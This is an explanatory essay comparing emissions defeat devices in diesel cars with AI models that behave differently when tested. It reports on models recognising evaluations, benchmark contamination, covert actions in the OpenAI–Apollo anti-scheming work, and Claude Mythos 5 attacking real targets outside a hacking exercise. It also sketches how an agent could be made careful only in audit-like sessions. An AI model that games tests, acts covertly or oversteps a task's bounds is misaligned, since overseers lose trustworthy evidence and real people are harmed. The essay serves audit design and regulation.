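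## How vehicles passed emissions tests and polluted on the road

A product can meet a strict limit during a test and exceed it in everyday use. For years, diesel cars met laboratory limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm health and help form ground-level ozone, but many emitted several times as much on the road. Some makers had programmed their engines to recognise the test, which was illegal. Others had only tuned their engines to do well in it, and courts still disagree about how much of this tuning the law allowed.

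### Twenty minutes on rollers

Before a company can sell a new type of car in the EU, a national authority has to approve it. The maker supplies a test car, often a prototype, and the approval covers every car of the same design. Until 2017 the main emissions test was the New European Driving Cycle. In it, a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds while the wheels turned on rollers, in a room at 20°C to 30°C, as Cockerill (2026) explains in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a High Court judgment from London.

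The cycle lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 km. It repeated a gentle city drive four times and ended with a faster section that briefly reached 120 km/h. Technicians collected the exhaust and worked out how much of each pollutant the car had emitted per kilometre. The Euro 5 standard allowed a diesel car to emit an average of up to 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and its successor, Euro 6, allowed up to 80. The main US test worked the same way but used a different drive of about 31 minutes.

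The test is public, so any laboratory can repeat it and every maker faces the same conditions. But makers also know which speeds, temperatures and gear changes the test uses. Both sides in the London case agreed that the EU's numerical limits applied only in the test, so a car that emitted more on the road didn't break them.

Carmakers had good reasons to control emissions differently on the road than in the test. *Exhaust gas recirculation* feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature so that less NOx forms. It also produces more soot and usually uses more fuel. An engineer could therefore recirculate a lot of exhaust in the conditions the test covered and less in others. A committee of the European Parliament had already warned in the 1990s that some cars met very strict limits in the test but polluted far more than ordinary cars in the cold.

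Fuel consumption figures show how far results on a published test can drift from real-world performance. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares official figures with the fuel drivers use. According to Auto Express' *Gap between official and real-world fuel economy grows to 42 per cent*, the average gap in Europe grew from 9% in 2001 to 42% in a later analysis of over a million vehicles. Some gap is expected because the test is a short drive in a warm room, which is easier than most journeys. But the test didn't get any easier over that period, so this can't explain why the gap grew. Makers were probably getting better at the test faster than they were making cars more efficient, and they didn't need software that recognised the test to do so.

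### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Volkswagen used such software. Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed it in *How They Did It* from the code in the engine's computer and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The software treated each drive as a test until something ruled this out. When the engine started, the software checked that the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within broad ranges, which they normally were. It then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed.

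Every official test prescribes the car's speed at each moment, so the distance it covers is also fixed. The software stored up to seven pairs of curves, each pair giving the shortest and longest distances that would fit a particular test. Once the distance driven fell outside every pair, the software switched to different engine settings for the road. The documents called the test setting an "acoustic condition", which suggested that it had to do with engine noise.

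On the road, the engine could recirculate less exhaust and inject fuel differently, which spared the soot filter. Contag and colleagues cite a legal complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that the filter would otherwise have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000. They examined 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential test detector in 406.

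They also found a much simpler trick in the Fiat 500X. Its exhaust system has a NOx trap that must be purged regularly, which uses extra fuel. From 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, the software purged the trap less often. The European test would have ended about seven minutes earlier. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and a timer that outlasts the test arguably doesn't detect it.

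### Three cars on Californian roads

Volkswagen's software was discovered because researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. Regulators couldn't have found it by repeating the official test, because the cars would have passed every time. The ICCT commissioned the road measurements for about $69,000, according to the university's emissions centre (CAFEE, 2019).

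*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports emissions from three cars fitted with portable instruments and driven on motorways, in cities, and up and down a mountain road. California's regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers. The report didn't name the models, but the Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines and Emissions (CAFEE) later did.

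| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit | NOx in the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) | Not tested |

The researchers ruled out several innocent explanations. Cold engines pollute more, but they had warmed up all three cars before each drive. The portable instrument's readings weren't too high either, since they were slightly lower than those from the laboratory's equipment when both measured the Passat on rollers. And a diesel car could stay within the limit on most of the routes, as the BMW did.

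Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be using less of the fluid that neutralises NOx so that owners had to refill it less often. They didn't accuse Volkswagen of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

California's regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. In September 2015, more than a year after the report, the company admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation alleging that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

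A week later, the EPA began testing every 2015 and 2016 diesel model on the US market with new procedures designed to expose such software. ScienceBlog reported that these tests led directly to a second notice on 2 November, for larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche engines. The software had been in cars since the 2009 model year, but regulators found more of it within six weeks of starting to look for it.

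EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists about 590,000 affected vehicles in the US, and Fortune (2016) put the worldwide total at more than 11 million. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the first US claims. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion in civil settlements. By July 2026 its fines and compensation had passed €32 billion, mostly in the US, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

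### Earlier warnings

From 1991 to 1995, General Motors made the engines of some Cadillacs burn a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, to prevent stalling. This produced extra carbon monoxide, which official tests missed because they were run with the air conditioning off. Contag and colleagues report that the company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

In 1998 seven truck engine makers agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties to settle US charges over engines that controlled NOx in the official test but not on the highway. The trucks also influenced European law. Cockerill quotes Lange, a member of the European Parliament, recalling in 2016 that software in American trucks was one of his reasons for proposing a European ban on such devices.

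In 1998, the EU banned software that recognised emissions tests. The same directive introduced the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed, public test that such software could recognise.

### What the law counts as a defeat device

Volkswagen's cars were illegal even though they had passed the test, because the law restricts a car's design as well as its laboratory emissions. US and EU law both define a *defeat device* as a part of the design that senses something such as temperature or speed and uses it to make the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use.

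Both laws make exceptions for starting the engine, for conditions that the official test already substantially covers, and for preventing damage or accidents. The EU's version of the last exception is slightly narrower because the device must be necessary both to protect the engine and to keep the vehicle safe. The US also exempts emergency vehicles.

US and EU procedures differed more than their definitions. The ICCT (2016) pointed out that US makers have to list every device that adjusts the emission controls and justify each one when they apply for approval. The EU began to require similar information only in May 2016. Until then, a European authority could approve a car without knowing that its controls weakened in cold weather.

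In tests after the Volkswagen scandal, the UK government found no other maker using Volkswagen's kind of software, but many cars far exceeded the laboratory limits on the road. Makers commonly reduced exhaust recirculation at low temperatures, saying that soot would otherwise build up in the engine. If the ban on weakening emissions controls had allowed exceptions to protect parts from gradual wear, it could have become almost meaningless.

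The EU Court of Justice rejected most of that argument in a series of rulings that Cockerill summarises. In December 2020 it decided that "damage" had to be sudden, so clogging and ageing didn't count. In 2022 it considered a Volkswagen that fully controlled NOx only between 15°C and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The court ruled that a maker could justify such limits only if they prevented an immediate risk that would make the car dangerous to drive, and only if no other technical solution existed when the car was approved. A device that operated for most of the year could never be justified. In a later case the court added that high costs didn't justify a device, and that one that cut recirculation by even 15% could count as a defeat device.

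Cockerill took a narrower view in July 2026, in a case on behalf of about 1.6 million car owners. The owners argued that emission controls had to work almost exactly as well on the road as in the test, even at −15°C. By Cockerill's account, that requirement would have condemned all or nearly all diesel cars built to the Euro 5 and Euro 6 standards. Some makers' arguments would have allowed them to do almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

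According to the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and its purpose must be to make the emissions controls work better when it does. Higher emissions on the road are not enough to prove that a car has one. The owners' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), say the judge, Cockerill, found prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns. Under a broader definition, Cockerill would have found defeat devices in cars from every manufacturer in the trial, although most of the individual allegations would still have failed.

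Mercedes and the owners' lawyers said they might appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reported that, in the next stage of the case, Mercedes argued it owed its customers nothing because they had not lost anything.

### Testing on the road

Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have also had to take a test on public roads. A tester attaches a portable instrument to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, covering about a third of the distance in towns, a third on rural roads and a third on motorways. No two drives are the same, so software can't recognise the test by matching the journey to a stored curve. But the rules limit the temperature, speed and altitude, so a maker can still optimise a car for conditions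 within those limits.

The EU also let cars emit more on the road than in the laboratory. Regulators multiply the laboratory limit by a *conformity factor* to get the road limit. The first factor was 2.1, so a Euro 6 diesel car could emit 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road instead of 80. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor in court. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the European Commission had no power to loosen limits that legislators had set, but the Court of Justice overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to bring the case. Regulators have meanwhile lowered the factor in stages.

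Some margin is fair, since portable instruments are less exact than laboratory ones and a steep hill or a traffic jam can affect the result. But when Thompson and colleagues compared the two kinds of equipment on the Passat, the NOx readings differed by less than 20%. A factor of 2.1 allows an excess of 110%, so much of that margin must have served to give carmakers time to redesign their cars. The same factor would raise the imaginary coding agent's limit from 1,000 deletions a day to 2,100. A regulator that wanted to allow for both measurement error and a transition should set the two allowances separately and give the transition allowance an end date.

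EU law required cars already in use to keep meeting the limits, but testers checked this by repeating the same laboratory cycle, which Volkswagen's software would have recognised on an old car as easily as on a new one. The US had long run independent tests of cars on the road, and in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), the ICCT's Uwe Tietge gave this as the reason the gap in fuel consumption had grown much less there. Since September 2020, EU rules have required national authorities to test cars already on the market, and the Commission can also test them and fine their makers.

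Testers can also learn a lot by changing the laboratory test slightly. German officials ran cars through the usual cycle with the engine already warm, which should make it easier to pass. Some models from every maker they tested exceeded the limits in this or similar variations. The ICCT (2019) recommends varying the test systematically. In two cars, it found that emissions rose sharply after small changes in temperature, and the controls also seemed to respond to the length of the test and the preparation beforehand.

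A suspicious test result doesn't show why emissions rose. The ICCT reviewed tests of diesel cars built before the road test became compulsory. It considered the NOx levels suspicious in 77% to 100% of the tests and vehicle averages, depending on the group. The London court heard months of evidence about similar cars and concluded that no method of isolating the effect of a single engine setting was entirely satisfactory.

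### What improved and what didn't

The EU also replaced the old laboratory cycle in 2017. The new one is twice as long and includes faster driving and harder acceleration, which made the official fuel figures much more realistic. Carbon dioxide emissions depend directly on fuel use, and for cars from 2018, the ICCT put the gap between official and real emissions at 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024).

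Then the gap began to grow again. By 2022 it was 14.1%, as Russel (2024) reported in *CO2 emissions from cars in the EU 14% higher than manufacturers claim*. Official emissions had fallen by 7.3% in four years, but emissions on the road had fallen by only 2.3%, so more than two thirds of the official reduction hadn't happened on the road. The road test limits NOx but not carbon dioxide, so for carbon dioxide makers still had to pass only the laboratory test. A better laboratory test had reduced the gap once, but makers still had an incentive to optimise for it.

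New cars in the EU now carry meters that record how much fuel they use. Carmakers and national governments report the data, and the European Environment Agency publishes how far it differs from the official figures. The meters record ordinary driving, so the car's software has no test to detect, but regulators have to trust the data that carmakers report.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

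An AI developer has the same kind of incentive as a carmaker. A coding agent that asks for confirmation before every risky command will delete less, but it will also annoy its users. A developer could make the agent ask only when a session resembles the auditor's test, which would amount to a defeat device. The developer might also imitate Fiat's timer by making the agent careful only for the first hour of a session, if test sessions never last longer.

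A requirement like the American one for carmakers to list every device would help with AI testing. It could make developers declare each system prompt, filter and rule that changes how the agent behaves, and explain when each applies. An auditor could then check that the test used the same setup as the released product.

But the list would cover only what people had built. Somebody had to write Volkswagen's software, and Contag and colleagues could find it by reading the code. An AI model may learn to behave better when it detects a test, even if nobody intended that. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so reading the code would not reveal this, and the developer could honestly declare that it had not cheated.

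The choice of legal definition therefore matters more for AI than for cars. Under Cockerill's approach, an agent that had learned by accident to behave differently in tests might not count as having a defeat device, because nobody had intended it to. The EU Court's approach puts more weight on behaviour in normal use and would suit AI better. A regulator could fail any agent whose misbehaviour rate was clearly higher in use than in the test, and consider intent only when deciding how severely to punish the developer.

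Such a rule would need exceptions, as the one for engines does. A good agent should be more careful with a company's customer records than with a temporary folder, so the auditor would have to compare sessions with similar risks.

Misbehaviour is also harder to measure than exhaust. A portable instrument gives a reading on every drive, so a few trips were enough to show that the Jetta was far over the limit. Deletions are rare, so an auditor has to examine many sessions to find any. If the coding agent deleted data at 15 times its limit of 1 in 10,000, an auditor who examined 2,000 real sessions would have about an 80% chance of finding at least two deletions. With an agent exactly at the limit, the auditor would find that many less than 2% of the time. For an agent at twice the limit, the auditor would need about 100,000 sessions for a similar chance of catching it.

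AI is easier to investigate than vehicles in one respect. The experts in London struggled to separate the effect of one engine setting from those of the weather, the traffic and the driver. But an auditor can run the coding agent many times with the same files and instructions, changing only the details that suggest a test. If the agent deletes more often without those details, their absence is the likely cause, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

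## Training to the test and recognising it

An AI developer can tune the coding agent to a test, much as carmakers tuned their cars, by training it on the test scenarios or by testing many versions and submitting the one that scored best by chance. The agent may also behave better when it recognises a test, just as software in Volkswagen's cars cut emissions when it detected one. In each case, the agent can pass while users lose as much data as before.

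| How the agent passes | What happens to the measured rate | What fresh scenarios of the same kind would show |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test scenarios | It falls on those scenarios and on close copies | A rate nearer the true one |
| Choosing the version with the best score | It falls because the chosen version was lucky | The true rate, on average |
| Recognising the test | It usually falls, but can rise, wherever a scenario looks like a test | The same wrong rate |

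### Training on the test scenarios

Researchers call test material in a model's training data *contamination*. Suppose the agent deletes data in 2 of every 10,000 sessions, twice the limit. If it has learned to get through 60% of the test scenarios without deleting anything, and behaves as before in the rest, the test will measure a rate of 0.8 in 10,000, which is below the limit.

Contamination can happen by accident when people copy public tests into code repositories, forums and new datasets, and developers collect this material as training data. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), the evaluation of GPT-3 in 2020 flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds that developers acting in good faith come to favour techniques that suit the tests everyone uses.

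*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much a model's scores can rise when it is trained on the test questions. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples. They trained another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six maths and science tests, which added about 3,700 examples. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on those tests and the contaminated copy averaged 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. The gain from contamination varied by test, with the score on one competition rising from 21.7% to 40.0% and the score on another not changing.

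Those tests measure ability. For safety, there is evidence from guardrails, which are filters meant to catch harmful requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten of them and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts. The study treats this as a sign of possible contamination. The evidence supports little more than that, because the new prompts may have been harder.

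A developer can raise a model's test score by training on similar questions, without having the test itself. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on different amounts of data from the site. When Arena data rose from none to 70% of the training mix, the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain could be a real improvement at answering the questions people ask on the site, but Singh and colleagues think that developers with more of this data are fitting their models to Arena rather than making them better in general.

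Cheating is harder to distinguish from good practice when a test measures misbehaviour. A developer that trains its agent on thousands of confusing folders, so that it learns to leave people's files alone, is doing what a regulator would want. But the agent may have learned either to be careful in general or only how to handle folders of that kind, and its score on the folders it practised on can't show which.

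An agent with internet access can also find test material during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes running the model on a public test of finding obscure facts online. Answers had leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases the model identified which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Choosing the luckiest version

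Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the agent, each of which deletes data in 1 of 10,000 sessions on average, and tests each one in 100,000 sessions. Each version will average 10 deletions, but the lowest count among the 20 will average only 4.6. If the developer publishes only that count, the agent will appear to be more than twice as safe as it is.

Developers often choose between versions, and they should. When the versions differ in safety, the one with the best score is probably among the safer ones. That score is still partly luck, so the developer can use it to pick a version but not to prove that the version meets the limit. In new tests of 100,000 sessions each, the chosen version in the example would average 10 deletions again.

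Singh and colleagues found selection of this kind on Chatbot Arena, which let a few companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers estimate that choosing the best of ten versions can add about 100 points to a score. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of direct comparisons. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the company sold. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but they disclosed this and tested private versions of their own to measure the advantage.

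### How feedback wears out a secret test

Even with a held-out test, the developer learns something from every score and can eventually fit the agent to scenarios that nobody at the company has seen.

An agent might fail 400 of the 1,000 scenarios in a secret stress test. Its developer then tries 100 small changes to the system prompt, submitting the agent with each one separately. None of the changes makes any difference in real use, but in the test each one fixes two scenarios and breaks two others on average, purely by chance. About 40 of the changes will appear to help, by about two failures each. If they affect different scenarios, the developer can combine them and lower the failure rate from 40% to about 32% without making the agent any safer.

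A *holdout* is data kept back for checking results. The usual statistical guarantees for a holdout apply only if the developer decided what to test before seeing any results from it. Here the final prompt depends on 100 earlier answers from the same holdout, so those guarantees no longer apply.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The developer can use its own practice data freely but can reach the secret data only through a program. In one version, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the practice score, which tells the developer almost nothing new about the secret scenarios. If they disagree, it returns the secret score with random noise added. It can give only a fixed number of these noisy answers before the developer needs a new secret set.

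This makes a secret test last longer, though not indefinitely. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad ideas the method can handle grows with the square of the size of the holdout. A holdout twice as large can therefore handle about four times as many changes that looked good in practice but failed on the secret data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar relationship as nearly the best any computationally efficient method can achieve when it must answer arbitrary questions of this type.

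The noise makes the method poorly suited to the coding agent's main limit. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters when the agent fails 40% of a stress test, but it is 50 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. For rare deletions, the auditor would do better to report only a pass or a fail, and to use new sessions each time.

### Practice sets, submission limits and fresh scenarios

A regulator can publish a practice set, so that developers know what the test demands, and keep a second set of the same kind for the decision. *Measuring what Matters* recommends keeping a held-out set. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the developer trained on the practice set. But secret tests can still leak. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that restricted tests can enter training data indirectly, for example when one model is trained on another's output. An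 auditor who sends the secret scenarios to a model on the developer's servers also gives the developer a copy, which it can keep unless a contract or a technical barrier prevents it.

Checking for contamination can't replace keeping the test secret. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, notes that every detection method looks for past contamination and none can certify that a test will stay uncontaminated. A report of no contamination shows only that one method, with the access it had, didn't find any.

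To limit selection, Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap the number of versions a company can test at once, for example at three. Publishing every score is more useful for a release limit, because readers can see whether a pass was the first attempt or the twentieth, and the statistical test can allow for the repeated tries. The cap does less, since a company testing three versions at a time could still test dozens in a year.

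Fresh scenarios deal with both training and selection. They are easy to get for ordinary use, because users of the coding agent open ten million new sessions every day. The auditor could require the developer to submit a final version and then draw only sessions that users opened after the submission. The developer holds the session records and may well have used older ones for training, but it can't have trained the final version on sessions that hadn't happened yet.

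Stress tests are harder to renew because somebody has to write the scenarios. A program can generate new ones from a template, but a developer can train on the template. New scenarios may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it hard to tell why a score changed.

Testing an older model can help show whether a developer trained on the test. Suppose the coding agent fails 2% of the old scenarios and 6% of the new ones. The auditor also tests a model whose training ended before the old set was published, and it fails 10% of the old scenarios and 15% of the new ones. The new set therefore seems to be about 1.5 times as hard, so the coding agent should have failed about 3% of it. It failed 6%, which suggests that its developer trained on the old set. This assumes that the new scenarios are harder for both models in the same proportion, so the auditor should use several older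 models if available.

### How often models recognise a test

None of these defences helps much if the agent recognises tests in general. The rate that an auditor measures is then a mixture:

measured rate = share of tests recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

Suppose the agent never deletes anything when it thinks it is in a test, and otherwise deletes data in 2 of 10,000 sessions. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests. On average, the auditor will measure 0.02 deletions per 10,000 sessions, while users experience 1.9. The agent would almost certainly pass even the test with 194,400 runs, which allows 12 deletions, because it would make only 0.4 on average. A longer test would make the auditor more confident in the measured rate without bringing it closer to the rate users experience.

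The figures of 99% and 5% are realistic. Williams and colleagues showed complete records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The copies identified 98.9% to 100% of the runs as tests in every group of traditional tests, including maths questions, coding tasks and private tests that OpenAI had never published. They also classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. In most of these, people seem to have been trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. For conversations from Deployment Simulation, in which a new model answers real users' earlier messages, the figure was 5.12%.

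The copies relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour, and for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about how somebody will grade or supervise the work.

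| GPT-5.2 | Real use | Deployment Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

In the tests of cheating, GPT-5.2 could therefore have recognised a test in anywhere from 1% to 100% of runs, depending on what counts as recognition. On every measure, though, the simulated conversations were close to real use, while the behaviour tests were far from it. This strongly supports using replayed sessions to judge whether a model meets the limit. The argument is weaker for a coding agent, because these conversations came from ChatGPT and a simulated computer offers many more chances for something to look artificial.

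Models now recognise tests more often. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports that the share of behaviour tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of the model's training. This part was meant to make o3 more capable. It came before any safety training, and its data contained no such tests. Longer reasoning didn't explain the rise, since metagaming also increased in tests where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

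Anthropic looks for the same thing inside its models, using a score that measures whether a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collects the published results: 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The methods are too different for these figures to be compared with OpenAI's. In the same essay, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader who knows that 43% of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 is doubtful still can't tell whether the model is better or worse than it looks.

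OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses test recognition as part of the question of whether results from fixed tests hold in the real world. The company now combines those tests with simulated deployment, audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring during training and internal use.

### The anti-scheming experiment

A model's ability to recognise tests matters to a limit only if it changes how the model behaves. The best-known evidence that it does comes from a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained OpenAI models to avoid *covert actions*, such as withholding or distorting information that the user needs, by teaching them to reason about written principles against deception before acting. The models took fewer covert actions, but they also recognised tests more often. Apollo's chief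 executive, Hobbhahn (2025), wrote in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of this training at least doubled how often they did so.

The models might have become more honest, or they might have become better at noticing when honesty would be checked. To separate these explanations, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed a model's reasoning that it was in a test, and decreased when they copied such reasoning into runs that had none. The differences were statistically clear, so recognising the test caused at least some of the good behaviour.

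Increased test recognition probably didn't cause the whole fall in covert actions. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of runs when it doesn't recognise the test and 5% when it does. If training doubled recognition from 10% to 20% of runs and changed nothing else, covert actions would fall only from 18.5% to 17%. A much larger fall would need another explanation, which could be real improvement or recognition that the model never wrote down. Hobbhahn similarly notes that removing the visible reasoning in the edited runs may not have removed everything behind it.

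The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by excluding training examples in which the model mentioned being tested. The model still came to recognise tests more often, even though the training was short. Hobbhahn concludes that developers should expect this from modern training in general, and worries that every attempted fix could hide the recognition without reducing it.

OpenAI's later work on o3 shows how hard it can be to interpret a good result. In a test of whether a model under pressure falsifies a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of the capability training OpenAI studied to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write about being graded. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which.

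The UK AI Security Institute faced the same ambiguity in October 2026, while investigating a July incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute reports that when it recreated the situation, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognising the test. The attack rates alone can't settle this, because either cause would lower them.

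### When recognition makes behaviour worse

A model that thinks nothing is at stake may also behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (Abdelnabi and Salem) likewise notes that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when they see no real consequences.

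A model's behaviour seems to depend more on the purpose it attributes to a test than on whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* tested one open model, Qwen3-32B, on potentially harmful requests. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its boundaries.

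OpenAI found something similar with agents. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for substantially improved their results, and giving them a false purpose substantially worsened them. The gaps between tests and real work were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

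Newer models may respond to simpler hints. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts a model to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and the author calls it tentative. But if it holds up, a regulator can't assume that a new model will react to a test as the last one did.

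### What a rule should do with recognised tests

The simplest approach is to discard every run in which the agent recognised the test, but with traditional tests this would leave very few runs. If the agent recognised the test in 99% of runs, the auditor would need about 3 million runs to obtain 30,000 usable ones, and those might be unusual in other ways. With replayed sessions, discarding 5% of runs would raise the minimum from 29,956 clean runs to only about 31,600.

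Even then, the auditor can discard only the results where they can see that the model recognised the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring a model's output will systematically miss recognition that the model acts on without stating. A rule that discarded results only when the model stated its recognition would also favour models that don't state it, and developers might end up training models not to. Such a rule would throw out evidence of real faults too, since an agent that deletes files because it believes they are fake may wrongly believe the same of real files in a customer's system. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation.

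The auditor could therefore count every deletion, but count clean runs only if the agent showed no sign of recognising the test. If recognition didn't change the agent's behaviour, this would overstate its deletion rate by about 5% in replayed sessions, which is tolerable. In a traditional test that the agent recognises 99% of the time, it would overstate the rate a hundredfold, so the approach works only with realistic scenarios.

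A regulator could instead add a safety margin and require the measured rate to be, for example, no more than a fifth of the limit. That is roughly the factor by which one sentence changed Fable 5.2's rate of cheating. For its predecessor, the measured rate would have had to be less than a tenth of the limit. The margin would also be unfair to the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study, which behaved better in real work than in tests. It fails in the most dangerous case, when an agent never misbehaves if it recognises a test, because the measured rate will be close to zero and multiplying it by five doesn't bring it near the true rate.

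The third approach is to make the developer show that recognising a test doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The LessWrong essay *a framework for eval awareness* separates whether a model recognises a test from whether it behaves differently there. Only a difference in behaviour makes the measured rate wrong, so an agent could recognise every test without undermining the limit, provided it acted as usual.

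The auditor could compare paired runs that differ only in the clues that suggest a test, and require the upper bound on the ratio of the deletion rate with the clues to the rate without them to be below 1.5. If the clues made no difference, the test would need about 256 deletions in total for a 90% chance of meeting this requirement. That would take about 2.6 million runs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but only about 5,100 in a stress test where the agent fails 5% of the time. The stress test is practical, but it would only show that recognition makes no difference in confusing folders, and the auditor would have to assume the same for ordinary sessions.

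A model might still recognise a test after the auditor has removed every clue that a person would notice, and the scenario would then produce the same reassuringly low rate of misbehaviour with or without those clues. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can try to suppress the recognition itself. Hobbhahn reports that when Anthropic weakened features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. But suppression can affect other things the model does, and if behaviour doesn't change, the suppression may have failed.

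Before relying on either method, the auditor should try it on a model deliberately trained to behave well only in tests. If the method doesn't expose that model, the auditor can't use it to clear the coding agent. To do this properly, outside researchers would need far more access than they usually get. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a step towards such access. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining models during training, testing and internal use.

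## Legal force and checks after release

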